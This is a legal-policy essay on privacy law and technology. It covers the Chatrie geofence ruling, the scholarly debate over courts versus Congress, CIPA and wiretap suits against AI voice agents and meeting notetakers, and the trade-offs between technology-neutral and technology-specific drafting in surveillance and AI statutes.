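| *Carpenter* | 2011 | June 2018 | About seven years |
| *Chatrie* | June 2019 | June 2026 | Seven years |

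Much of this delay is built into the system. Prosecutors have to charge someone, a trial judge has to rule on the evidence, and at least one appeals court has to consider the case before the justices do.

In *Chatrie*, the technology changed before the Court ruled. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Other companies, including Apple and Uber, had received such warrants, but Google was the only one known to respond. The police therefore could not have repeated the search by the time of the ruling.

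Tokson reports that Google changed its storage almost immediately after the Fourth Circuit panel heard the case. He blames the government, which he argues could have kept access to the data if it had gotten warrants instead of claiming that it didn't need them. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it, since Google may also have wanted to stop answering thousands of demands a year.

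The ruling still matters because judges can apply its reasoning to location data that other companies hold, as Kagan applied *Carpenter* to Google. But Just Security notes that the justices did not say whether police may buy such data from brokers.

### Kerr's case for caution

Alito's call for modesty resembles an argument that Orin Kerr made 22 years earlier in *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies* (Kerr, 2004). The paper begins with *Kyllo*, a case about a crude thermal imager. Justice Antonin Scalia acknowledged that the Court could have decided the case without a broad rule, but he wrote one to protect people from more powerful devices, including some that nobody had invented yet. Kerr saw this as an example of what he called the "popular view" that judges should respond first, and legislators second, when technology threatens privacy. He traced that view to Brandeis's dissent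 in *Olmstead*.

Kerr thought this view had the two institutions backwards. He argued that a legislature can consult experts, write rules for a whole field and revise them at any time, while a judge sees one set of facts, often after the technology has moved on. He estimated that Fourth Amendment rules lag at least a decade behind statutes and current technology. He also argued that scholars had misread the history. In his account, judges applying *Katz* had mostly protected privacy where property law would have protected it anyway, and most of the protection against new technologies had come from Congress.

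Kerr's example of a judicial mistake in *Technology, privacy, and the courts* was *United States v. Bach*. The trial judge held that a police officer must be present whenever an internet company searches its servers to comply with a warrant. The judge meant to protect privacy, but company employees do the searching. Kerr explained that the rule would either have slowed investigations for no benefit or forced police to station officers permanently at internet companies. An appeals court overturned the ruling.

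In that article, a reply to two critics, Kerr limited his claim to a practical one about whether courts or legislatures make fewer mistakes. He accepted that the Fourth Amendment had some role in cases about developing technologies, and he did not defend the old trespass rule.

### Solove and Swire reply

Solove replied that Kerr was comparing judges with a better legislature than the actual Congress. The Wiretap Act did not cover silent video, but the foreign intelligence statute did, so a foreign spy had more statutory protection from a hidden camera without a microphone than an American citizen did. When Solove wrote in 2005, Congress had also passed no laws on facial recognition, satellite images or thermal imaging. Its privacy rules for records depended on who held the information, so a medical detail protected at a hospital might be unprotected on a health website.

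Solove also argued that the statutes were unclear and that many lacked a suppression remedy. Kerr himself had described surveillance law as "famously complex, if not entirely impenetrable". Congress had not kept it up to date either, making major changes only in 1934, 1968, 1978, 1986 and 2001. Solove saw Kerr's *Bach* example as evidence that judges could learn what they needed to know, because the appeals court had corrected the mistake after Kerr filed a brief explaining the technology.

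According to Solove, Kerr (2005) replied in *Congress, the Courts, and New Technologies* that this comparison was unfair because it set real statutes against ideal constitutional rules. The objection has some merit, because the judges Solove wanted to be bolder belonged to the same institution that had decided *Miller* and *Smith*, and those rulings were why Congress had to act. Solove responded that he was asking whether people would have been better off if the courts had applied the Fourth Amendment, a question that matters for what judges should do next.

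In *Katz is Dead. Long Live Katz* (2004), Peter Swire agreed with much of Kerr's history but drew the opposite lesson. He thought *Katz* had done even less for privacy than Kerr believed. In 1967 the Court also dropped the "mere evidence" rule, which had prevented the government from using search warrants to seize many private papers because it had no property claim to them. The justices expected the shift from property to privacy to increase protection overall, but Swire argued that it gave the government access to diaries and other papers, while the *Katz* test had protected nobody outside wiretapping.

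*Kyllo* was an awkward exception to that claim even in 2004, and *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* have since made the claim outdated. Swire also predicted that internet telephone companies would routinely record calls, and that police could then obtain the recordings as stored records without regard to *Katz*. The legal part of this prediction now looks much less likely, because Kagan listed emails and documents on Google's servers among the things that users reasonably regard as their own.

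Solove and Swire both proposed that the Court set basic principles and let Congress supply the details, as happened when *Berger* gave the drafters of the Wiretap Act a list of defects to fix. Solove imagined a statute that let police use thermal imagers with a court order weaker than a warrant. He argued that judges should not strike it down just because it differed from *Kyllo*, but should ask whether it limited the scope of searches, aimed them at particular suspects and put someone in charge of supervising the police.

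### The claims against the record

Kerr observed that judicial deference has often led Congress to legislate. The rulings in which the Court declined to protect people give him some support:

| Ruling for the government | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| *Olmstead* (1928), telephone taps | Banned "intercept and divulge" in 1934, perhaps by accident |
| *Miller* (1976), bank records | Required a subpoena or similar demand, usually with notice, in 1978 |
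| *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), a search of a newspaper's office | Generally required a subpoena instead of a search in 1980 |
| *Smith* (1979), dialled numbers | Required a court order in 1986, which judges must grant on request |
| *Dow Chemical* (1986), magnified aerial photographs | Nothing by 2005, according to Solove |

Waiting for Congress has usually produced a statute, though often a weak one. Congress responded within two years on bank records and newspapers. But it gave bank customers and telephone callers much less protection than a warrant requirement would have, and the response to *Olmstead* failed.

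Location data is a harder test of Kerr's argument, because Congress had every advantage he described. In 1985, Congress's technology advisers warned it about cellular location records and suggested requiring a court order. The general rule that Congress later adopted for company records let investigators get records of Carpenter's movements without probable cause. The Supreme Court's warrant requirement came late, 33 years after the warning and seven years after the search, but Congress had done nothing to make the ruling unnecessary.

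Neither courts nor legislatures do well at making clear rules. In 2018 the Supreme Court left open whether police needed a warrant for less than a week of location records, and officers waited eight years for the answer. Thirty-four years after Congress wrote the phrase "electronic storage," judges were still arguing about what it meant. *Chatrie* gives police a clear rule for phone-location data but creates more doubt about every other kind of record.

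Kerr's claim that judges lack technical information looks weak in light of *Chatrie*. Kagan's account of Location History is detailed and draws on the trial record and a brief from Google. She also cited a brief from Kerr himself on the uncertain success rate of geofence warrants. The justices understood the system very well, but it no longer existed by the time they ruled.

Neither side of the debate gave much attention to who makes the rules in the meantime. A judge who waits for Congress may be leaving them to a company's lawyers and engineers. Google made the rules for geofence warrants. It helped write the three steps, made the Virginia police shorten their list, and finally ended the practice by moving the data. Email companies had done something similar when they insisted on warrants after *Warshak*. In both cases the companies protected their users, but they could have chosen otherwise,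 and no voter or defendant could have held them to their policies.

### Restoring the balance

In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2011) later offered a theory of what judges do when they no longer wait for legislatures. He argued that the Court tries to keep a steady balance between the police and the people they investigate. The justices increase protection when a new technology makes it much easier for the government to obtain evidence, and reduce it when the technology helps criminals avoid the police. In 1925, for example, they let officers search a car without a warrant because a smuggler could drive away while an officer went to find a judge.

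The theory explains rulings that otherwise look inconsistent. It fits *Kyllo*, where Scalia said he wanted to preserve the degree of privacy people had when the states adopted the Amendment. It also makes Kerr's earlier advice more precise. He treats judicial delay as a limit on adjustment because a judge who rules before a technology has settled may misjudge how far the balance has moved. On this view, some of the delay shown in the table above was useful. But seven years was too long in *Chatrie* if the aim was to rule on a settled technology before it disappeared.

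The theory is less helpful for deciding which balance to restore, as Gorsuch's question shows. Police in 1791 could have followed one suspect for two hours, so by that comparison Google's data gave the Virginia officers little new. But police in 1791 could not have gone back three weeks later and retraced the steps of everyone who had been near a bank. Criminals can also use phones to coordinate a robbery. Judges still have to decide for themselves which of these changes matters most.

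*Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a 2026 review in the Michigan Law Review of Kerr's book *The Digital Fourth Amendment*, makes the related complaint that the book offers "no grand theory" to guide judges through digital surveillance. Kerr relies largely on analogies, applying the older rules to digital cases wherever he can, rather than identifying the values that the Amendment protects and reasoning from them. He recognises, however, that digital data sometimes has features with no earlier counterpart.

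Judges are used to analogies, and analogies limit how far a single ruling can go. But they did not settle *Chatrie*. Kagan compared Location History to a personal journal, and Gorsuch compared Google to a valet looking after someone's keys. Alito compared Google to a travel agency that keeps a file on a client's trips and uses it to develop and advertise its own business. All three comparisons are partly accurate, because the data was both a diary for the user and a business record for Google.

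## Old wiretap statutes applied to AI products, 2022 to 2026

*Chatrie* restrains the police but not businesses. Wiretap statutes apply to businesses as well as the government, so a customer who calls a restaurant and unknowingly gives her card number to an AI company's voice agent may be able to sue the company. Plaintiffs have brought such suits over website trackers and, more recently, over chatbots, voice agents and meeting note-taking software. Most rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a 1967 law meant to stop telephone tapping and secret recording.

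### From telephone lines to web pages

Plaintiffs usually sue under one or more of these rules:

| Rule | What it forbids | Whose consent makes the conduct lawful |
|---|---|---|
| CIPA section 631 | Tapping a telephone line, reading a message in transit, using what was learned, or helping someone else do any of these | Every party's |
| CIPA section 632 | Using a device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential conversation | Every party's |
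| CIPA section 632.7 | Recording certain calls on mobile or cordless telephones | Every party's |
| Federal Wiretap Act | Intercepting a wire, oral or electronic communication | Any one party's, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong) |

If Ben runs an AI notetaker on a video call without telling Anna, his legal position is much the same as if he had taped her. His own consent is normally enough under the federal Act but not under CIPA.

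The first part of section 631 forbids tapping telegraph and telephone wires. The next part covers messages passing over "any wire, line, or cable", which federal judges have held includes the internet. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2022), the federal appeals court for California and other western states applied that part to an insurance website. Florentino Javier alleged that an outside company had recorded what he typed and clicked while he requested a quote. The site asked him to accept its privacy policy only after he had entered his details, and the judges held that consent given afterwards did not count.

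Section 631 protects only the contents of a message, so judges have had to decide what counts as the contents of a web visit. They generally include search terms, but not a visitor's location or contact details. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), an analysis of a bill to amend CIPA, describes a suit over Meta's tracking code on hospital websites. The judge in that case treated web addresses containing words such as "colitis" as contents, because they were part of what patients were telling the hospital.

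### Tool or eavesdropper

A person cannot eavesdrop on his own conversation, so a restaurant does not violate section 631 by listening to its own callers. It is harder to say whether an AI company that answers or transcribes those calls is part of the restaurant's side of the conversation or a third party listening in.

California's telephone cases support both views. The state's courts had held that someone who tapes his own call has not wiretapped it. But in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), the California Supreme Court treated a lawyer as an eavesdropper for listening on a second handset, even though one caller had invited the lawyer to listen. A customer chooses to switch on an AI vendor's product, as a caller does a tape recorder, but the vendor, like the lawyer in *Ribas*, is a separate party with its own interests.

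In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had telephoned Verizon, Home Depot and other companies alleged that Google's call-centre software had transcribed and analysed their calls without their knowledge. Simpson's *Dressing old laws in class-action suits* describes the two tests the judge could apply. Under the *extension* test, the vendor is a third party only if it actually uses the conversation for its own purposes, while under the *capability* test it only has to be able to. The judge chose the capability test and let the case go forward, because Google's terms of service showed that it could use the data and Google did not dispute this.

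The judge relied mainly on the wording of section 631. One clause punishes people who use what they have intercepted, but the clauses on tapping and reading do not mention use. Requiring proof of use under every clause would add a condition that the legislature put in only one.

Another judge in the same federal district had reached the opposite result in *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a case about software that recorded visits to a weight-loss company's website. Because the plaintiffs did not allege that the software company had used the recordings for itself, the judge compared the company to a tape recorder and dismissed the claim.

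The capability test fits the statute's text better, and it also makes sense for callers, who cannot see what the vendor has promised its customer. But taken literally, it covers almost any company that stores recordings for others. Under that reading, if a restaurant moved its recordings from a back-office computer to a cloud service, the cloud company would count as a third-party eavesdropper. The test also gives vendors little reason to promise not to train on customers' calls, because the promise may not change their legal position unless they also make themselves unable to use the recordings.

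The two tests often lead to the same result, because AI companies tend to advertise that they learn from conversations. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), a woman alleged that an AI assistant had taken her Domino's pizza order, along with her address and card details, while she thought she was talking to an employee. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that Judge Susan Illston adopted the capability test. But according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025), she also pointed to ConverseNow's website, which described a "self-learning system" that processed millions of live conversations a month. The woman's claim would probably have survived under the extension test too. The choice of test matters most for vendors that keep customers' data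 but don't use it themselves.

Other arguments in *Ambriz* show how much the statute still depends on the 1960s telephone industry. Google argued that CIPA did not cover calls from smartphones. The judge disagreed, distinguishing a smartphone's telephone functions from its internet functions. Section 631 also exempts telephone companies, so for calls to Verizon the plaintiffs sued under a different section, which bars cable and satellite television companies from monitoring conversations in subscribers' homes. The judge let that claim proceed too.

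Federal law has its own exception for communications companies. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, an Illinois case, a patient alleged that RingCentral's AI telephone service had captured and transcribed calls to dental clinics. She sued only under the federal Act, and the judge dismissed her claim in January 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026), holding that RingCentral was acting in the ordinary course of its business as a telephone provider. A company that sold the same transcription software without running the telephone service might not have had that defence, although the caller would have lost just as much privacy.

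### Four suits and their status

Judges have mostly ruled on motions to dismiss, where they assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and decide whether the defendant would then have broken the law. Allowing a case to continue is therefore not a finding that anyone was wiretapped. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes three of the suits below, and MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports the ruling in the fourth.

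| Suit | What the plaintiffs allege | What the court had decided by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*, federal court | Otter's notetaker records online meetings without everyone's consent, and Otter trains its models on the recordings | In August the judge let the federal wiretap, CIPA and Illinois biometric claims proceed. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some privacy claims, with permission to amend |
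| *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, California state court | SoundHound's voice agent answered a call to Chipotle, transcribed it, took the caller's name and card details, and kept them to improve its models | No reported ruling |
| *Chamberlain v. Granola*, federal court | Granola's software transcribes meetings without appearing in them, and by default Granola uses anonymised data from some plans to improve its models | No reported ruling |
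| *Thele v. Google*, federal court | Google turned on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default, which let the AI analyse private messages | In July the judge dismissed the complaint. The plaintiffs have filed a new version |

Otter argued that it only provides a service to the account holder or meeting host who requests it. Judge Eumi Lee rejected this argument at the motion-to-dismiss stage because the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them to develop its own products, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). Those allegations would satisfy even the stricter extension test. But *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that several plaintiffs failed to show a reasonable expectation of privacy in their meetings.

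Justin Brewer, one of the Otter plaintiffs, has no Otter account. He says he joined a Zoom meeting where another participant was using the notetaker, and that by default Otter asks only the host for consent. Otter's privacy policy leaves account holders to get consent from everyone else. Granola's users have even more control over what others know. Granola offers a chat message and a video watermark to warn participants, but the plaintiff suing Granola says both are optional, and that the company advertises the lack of a visible bot as an advantage.

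The Chipotle caller heard a warning that the call "will be recorded". Her lawyers argue that the warning did not disclose that an AI company, SoundHound, would keep the conversation for its own use. They quote SoundHound's privacy policy to prove that use. A company that describes its data practices candidly may therefore be easier to sue, although hiding them would make it harder to show that callers consented.

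The *Thele* plaintiffs initially lost on standing, the rule that federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury. They alleged that Gemini could reach sensitive messages but did not identify any that it had read. In the Otter case, however, Lee accepted that recording, transcribing and keeping a private conversation was an injury in itself. So the ability to use data may be enough to make a vendor a third party under CIPA, but a plaintiff in federal court still has to show that something happened to her own data. Bleicher and Landis think the *Thompson* plaintiff probably omitted federal claims to keep the case in state court, where the standing rules can be looser.

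### Consent and the crime-or-tort exception

The obvious weakness in the federal claims against notetakers is that the person who switched on the software consented. The plaintiffs answer that consent is no defense when an interception is made to commit a crime or a tort. Brewer argues that training AI on his words invades his privacy and takes his property, so Otter cannot rely on anyone else's consent. The Granola plaintiff argues that violating CIPA and other laws also defeats the consent defense.

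The Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce's *Motion for Leave to File Brief* (2025), filed in a case about tracking software on hospital websites, argues that Congress meant the exception for blackmail, industrial espionage and similar schemes. The Chamber says the wrong must be separate from the interception and the main reason for it. This is a strong objection to the plaintiff's claim against Granola, because if breaking a state's all-party consent rule were enough, the federal one-party rule would mean little in states that require all-party consent. Congress also narrowed the exception in 1986 by removing the word "injurious".

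Brewer's theory is stronger because training happens after the recording and is a separate use of his words. But Otter can reply that its purpose was to improve a product and that any tort was a side effect.

### Damages for 10,000 callers

Under CIPA, a plaintiff can claim $5,000 per violation or three times the actual loss, whichever is greater, and does not need to have lost anything. The federal Act allows the greatest of $10,000, $100 for each day of violation, or the plaintiff's actual loss plus the violator's profits.

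Suppose a restaurant chain's voice agent unlawfully records 10,000 people, once each. Their CIPA claims would total $50 million and their federal claims $100 million. If everyone called twice and a court counted each call as a separate violation, the CIPA total would double to $100 million. The federal total would not change, because the $100 daily rate exceeds the $10,000 minimum only after 100 days. The Chamber makes the same calculation for UMass Memorial, a hospital group with almost 400,000 patients a year. If each patient visited its website once, the group would owe $4 billion, close to its annual revenue of $4.16 billion.

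Most defendants settle long before a judge awards such a sum. Apple paid $95 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to end a suit alleging that Siri recorded people who had not activated it. The people recorded may receive little of this money. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, a business coalition that lobbied to amend CIPA, cites an analysis of 64 health-care class actions in which lawyers received over $2 million per case on average and each class member received $17.67. At that rate, the 10,000 callers would get about $177,000 in total.

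### What the old law protects

California's modern privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, lets people opt out of the sale of their data. But it covers only larger companies and data-heavy ones, and only public agencies can enforce the opt-out. Opting out also requires knowing who has the data. Someone who never signed up for Granola has no account settings where they can refuse training, and a website visitor may not know which companies' code is running on the page.

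CIPA has filled some of this gap. Flo, an app that tracks women's reproductive health, had promised to keep users' information private but shared some of it through Meta's software. A jury found that Meta had violated section 632 by intentionally eavesdropping on or recording confidential communications. In May 2026 a judge also let a section 631 claim proceed against Meta for allegedly using its Android apps to match people's web browsing to their Meta accounts.

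Hidden collection of this kind is fairly common. In *Every Keystroke You Make*, Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025) measured how many websites let outside companies capture what visitors type. They built a browser that logged each time a page's code began listening for an action such as a key press, then visited a sample of 15,000 of the million most popular sites. Third-party code listened for keystrokes on 38.52% of them, and on at least 3.18%, or roughly 480 sites, it sent what it captured to another company's server. Some companies took email addresses that visitors had typed into a form but never submitted, and used them for marketing.

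The smaller figure is the better measure of possible wiretapping, because code can listen for key presses without sending them anywhere. Munir and colleagues call it a lower bound, and they do not claim that all 480 sites broke the law. Whether a site did would depend on consent and other facts.

### Judges who want a new statute

Judges who have to apply CIPA are among its strongest critics. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria called its language "a total mess" that was "virtually impossible" to apply online, and he suggested that the legislature start over. A patient had sued a treatment provider over Meta's tracking code on its website. Chhabria ruled for the provider because there was no evidence that Meta had read her communications while they were in transit. Plaintiffs can meet this requirement more easily in suits over voice agents and live notetakers,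 which have to process speech as people talk.

Judge Jay Bybee made a similar appeal when discussing the telephone clause of section 631 in *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025). He noted that the legislature had amended CIPA several times for cellular and cordless telephones but had never updated that section for the internet, and wrote, "It is not our job to do it for them."

Judges who read CIPA broadly also refer the problem to the legislature. In *Shah v. Fandom* (2024), a federal judge let visitors to a gaming website sue over trackers that had sent their IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices online, to other companies. The judge recognised that this could unsettle how the internet works, but thought only the legislature could narrow the statute. Judges on both sides defer to the same legislators, so in practice they disagree about whether the burden of waiting should fall on businesses,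 as it does under a broad reading, or on the people they record.

Businesses also object that they had no warning. The federal Act is a criminal statute, and the Chamber argues that the plaintiffs in the hospital case are using it to punish standard practices after the fact. This argument is persuasive for routine advertising software that companies had used openly for years. It would be weaker against a CIPA claim involving a company that sells secret recording as a feature, because California has required everyone's consent since 1967.

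### SB 690

The *Shah* claim relied on section 638.51, a pen register rule that California added in 2015 so that police could get court orders for dialling data. It forbids "any person" to use a pen register without an order, and defines a pen register as a "device or process" that records addressing information. In 2023 a federal judge held that software could be such a process. Most federal judges agreed, while most state trial judges thought the legislature had meant only telephones. No California appeals court had settled the question in a published opinion.

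These claims were easy to bring because nearly every website handles IP addresses. The Alliance for Legal Fairness counted about 600 CIPA lawsuits in early 2025 and 4,000 eighteen months later. In one example it gave, one lawyer represented another against some 40 plumbing and air-conditioning companies around Sacramento. CalMatters' *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law* (2026) reports that a family solar-panel business learned by mail that someone was suing it for over $35,000.

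Senator Anna Caballero's bill, SB 690, originally went much further than these cases required. It would have exempted anything done for a "commercial business purpose" from sections 631, 632 and 632.7 and the pen register rule. That would probably have ended most of the AI suits, since a company can easily describe answering a restaurant's calls or improving a transcription model as a business purpose. The state Senate passed the bill 35–0, but privacy groups warned that it would let companies spy on people to train AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also thought it too broad, and in July 2026 Caballero agreed to limit it to pen registers.

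The narrower bill passed the Assembly 66–0 on 28 August, according to Sidley's *California's SB 690 Clears the Legislature* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. From January 2027 individuals can no longer sue over pen registers on websites and apps, and the change also defeats their pending claims filed after 1 January 2025. The conduct remains illegal, and WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) notes that the state attorney general can still enforce the rule but has not yet focused on online business activity.

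SB 690 does not change the law behind the AI suits, because their CIPA claims rest on the sections that Caballero dropped from the bill. It may even lead to more of these suits. *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, 2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers are already moving to section 631 and the federal Wiretap Act, although those claims are harder to plead. When he signed the bill, Newsom asked the legislature to revisit other parts of CIPA, but an attempt to amend section 631 had stalled in 2025. In November 2026 a federal judge let a customer pursue a state wiretap claim against a laser hair removal chain for allegedly sharing her health information with Google, according to Law360's *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit*.

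## Technology-neutral and technology-specific drafting, from wiretaps to AI statutes

The pen register suits that SB 690 ended relied on the phrase "device or process". A definition limited to telephones would have protected the plumbers, but it would also have excluded police software that logs internet traffic. Anyone who writes a law about a technology has to decide how specifically to describe it. A technology-neutral rule refers to conduct or effects, while a technology-specific rule names a kind of device or system. Most statutes fall between the two. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) illustrates the range with four hypothetical rules for a park, which respectively ban AK-47s, guns, weapons, and any activity that might hurt others.

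### The case for neutral wording

In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), Paul Ohm writes that most people who have considered the question prefer technology-neutral rules. He disagrees, but he sets out their case first.

Technology-neutral rules last longer. Copyright law covers works fixed "by any method now known or later developed", so Congress need not amend that definition for each new kind of recorder. A federal computer-crime statute defines a computer so broadly that an appeals court read it to include mobile phones and iPods.

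Technology-neutral laws treat equivalent conduct alike. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, American agencies faced significant hurdles to monitoring a foreigner abroad if the call crossed a fibre-optic cable, and almost none if it went by satellite. Michael McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in 2007 that there was no reason to tie the nation's security to "a snapshot of outdated technology". Congress removed the distinction for foreign targets that year in a temporary law, and did so again in 2008.

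People who want more privacy also argue for technology neutrality. Cooper, for example, defends stronger protection for email as a step toward technology-neutral rules. Kerr, by contrast, has used technology neutrality to defend the third-party doctrine. The Cato Institute's *Kerr Defends Third Party Doctrine* summarises his view that a neutral rule stops criminals from using new technology to upset the balance between security and privacy.

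Legislators also need less foresight to write neutral wording. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told senators in 2006 that nobody should expect legislators to predict the future of telecommunications. Crootof and Ard add that a broad rule can prevent obvious harms while legislators learn enough to write a detailed one.

### Ohm's case against it

Ohm argues that each of these advantages has a cost, and that the costs are especially high in surveillance law.

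Equal treatment makes sense only if the technologies are alike. In the 2007 debate, officials said that almost all overseas calls had gone by satellite in 1978, so the later move to cables had brought calls under the law that Congress meant to leave out. David Kris, who later ran the Justice Department's national security division, replied that they were exaggerating, because both cables and satellites had carried large numbers of calls in 1978. Ohm does not decide who was right, but he suspects that legislators who already believed in neutrality saw little reason to find out.

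A long-lasting rule will also cover technologies that nobody considered when it passed. The hearings on CALEA, the 1994 law that requires phone companies to design their networks so they can be wiretapped, were almost entirely about digital telephone switches. The FCC later extended the law to broadband over the objections of universities and libraries. Ohm writes that a law that expands in this way "loses its tether to the evidence Congress considered".

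Ohm's main objection to technology-neutral surveillance laws is that their broad wording gives the executive branch, which does the surveillance, the power to decide what the law covers. Narrow wording makes officials go back to Congress when people change their equipment. Ohm calls this a "technology sunset". A narrow law stops working when the facts behind it have changed, whereas an ordinary sunset clause ends a law on a date that legislators had to guess.

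Ohm's best example is the pen register. The 1986 definition extended from landlines to cordless and mobile telephones without an amendment, but Ohm thinks its reference to dialled numbers could not cover the internet. The share of American households with internet access rose from 18% to 41.5% between 1997 and 2000. The Justice Department asked for a broader definition, and Congress refused several times before agreeing in October 2001. Ohm considers this timing close to ideal. A four-year sunset clause would have forced a vote in 1990, when there was little to discuss.

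The example supports Ohm's argument less than he thinks. Specific wording gave Congress another chance to decide, but could not ensure that it decided carefully. Congress held the new debate in the weeks after the September 11 attacks and adopted the wording that Ohm criticises.

Ohm relies on two background rules to explain what protects people after a narrow law stops applying. The Fourth Amendment is unclear enough to make government lawyers hesitate before approving a new surveillance method, and telephone and internet companies fear that their customers will sue them for helping with it. He concedes that the Fourth Amendment is itself technology-neutral, and that some companies cooperated readily after September 11. A larger gap is that the Fourth Amendment does not restrain private eavesdroppers at all, and in the 1980s it was doubtful whether it protected stored email from the police.

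His argument therefore works best for laws that give the government a power, because officials who lose a power when a law lapses have every reason to persuade Congress to restore it. People who lose a legal protection in the same way rarely have the Justice Department's access to Congress.

Even where specific wording is right, it can be too narrow. In 2000 the press reported that the FBI had a tool called Carnivore for monitoring internet traffic. Congress later required reports on the "DCS 1000 program", the FBI's new name for Carnivore, and on later versions. Ohm thinks statutes should never name a model number. He would use a term one or two levels more general than the most specific description, in this case "packet-capture device" rather than the much broader "software".

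### Who decides the next case

Crootof and Ard think legislators should choose between technology-specific and technology-neutral rules by asking which mistakes they can best tolerate and who should correct them. Specific rules tend to leave gaps, which the legislature or agency that wrote them has to fill. Neutral rules tend to apply too broadly, and judges, prosecutors and the regulated companies decide their limits. They can see the new technology, which the drafters could not, but they often decide after someone has already acted, which is hard on a defendant who faces prison. Crootof and Ard therefore think precision matters most in criminal law.

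Whether a rule names a technology is separate from how precise it is. A town in New York requires people who use leaf blowers to "exercise courtesy", which names a technology but is vague, while a ban on noise above 50 decibels at night is exact without naming one.

Their most useful warning is that technology-neutral wording can contain assumptions about technology that nobody notices at the time. A law that requires truckers to rest assumes that every truck has a human driver. English and American property law once gave landowners the air above their land "up to the heavens", which caused no trouble until there were aeroplanes.

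### Six wiretap rules compared

| Rule | How neutral was it? | How long did it work? | What broke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Intercept and divulge" (1934) | Fairly: it covered any wire or radio message and any method of tapping | It kept taps out of federal trials from 1937 to 1968, but never stopped the tapping | Undefined words, no lawful procedure, and enforcers who were tapping too |
| "Aural acquisition" (1968) | Partly: any device, but only sound | 18 years on paper, less in practice | Computers began to send private messages as data |
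| Cordless exclusion (1986) | Not at all: it named the radio link between handset and base | 8 years | Cordless telephones became common in homes |
| 180-day rule (1986) | Very: it gave only a number of days | About 10 years, until web mail; still in the statute | Storage became cheap and people stopped deleting their mail |
| "Electronic communication" (1986) | Very: "any transfer of signs, signals, writing" | 40 years so far | Nothing yet, though a missing phrase about storage nearly did |
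| Pen register, as widened in 2001 | Very: any "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information" | 25 years so far | It still applies, but to web addresses that reveal far more than a telephone number |

Six rules are too few to prove a pattern, and some of these ratings are debatable. Neutral wording seems to have helped, since the two definitions that still cover current technology do not name a device. But the 180-day rule does not name a device either, and it aged worse than any other rule in the table.

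Hidden assumptions explain more of the failures. Congress based the 180-day rule on the assumption that storage would stay expensive, "aural acquisition" on the assumption that people would go on speaking their private messages, and the cordless exclusion on the assumption that a neighbour with an ordinary radio could easily overhear the call. The term "electronic communication" has lasted because it depends very little on how a message travels or why someone sent it. But it did not make the law around it clear. An ACLU paper that calls ECPA "notably out of date" quotes a federal appeals court's 2002 complaint about "a confusing and uncertain area of the law".

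The pen register definition also depends on an assumption that its wording doesn't state. Congress kept the lenient 1986 standard for orders, treating internet addressing data as if it revealed no more than telephone numbers. This is the best evidence for Ohm's view, because the neutral wording stayed in use by giving investigators more than anyone had considered in 1986.

Assumptions about cost are therefore only one of several kinds, and they explain only one clear failure in the table. The 1934 rule does not fit the explanation at all. Telephones changed little while the Justice Department was evading the rule, so broader or narrower wording about technology would not have saved it.

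Specific wording did have one advantage, which Ohm's argument helps to explain. It made it easier for legislators to notice that a rule was obsolete, which they have to do before they can fix it. Anyone who read the cordless exclusion in 1994 could see what was wrong with it, and Congress fixed it by deleting a few words. But nobody could tell from the words "one hundred and eighty days" that the rule depended on the price of disk drives. The politics were also different, since police had nothing to gain from repairing the 180-day rule.

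### What the AI statutes name

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system in technology-neutral terms, as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Many of the Act's duties depend on what people use the system for, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan.

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by their intended purpose, on the assumption that each had a specific one. This works for software that screens job applications, but a general-purpose model can screen applications, write code and answer medical questions. Legislators added separate rules for such models, with the heaviest duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 (ten trillion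 trillion) floating-point operations, or steps of arithmetic, to train it.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures. Illinois's SB 315 also applies to large frontier developers and adds yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

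In Crootof and Ard's terms, a compute threshold is precise but not neutral. A developer can calculate in advance whether a model will exceed it, and an official can check the figure against the developer's records. But the threshold refers to one input to one way of building AI. Legislators chose it because training compute has been a reasonable guide to what a model can do, and that relationship can change.

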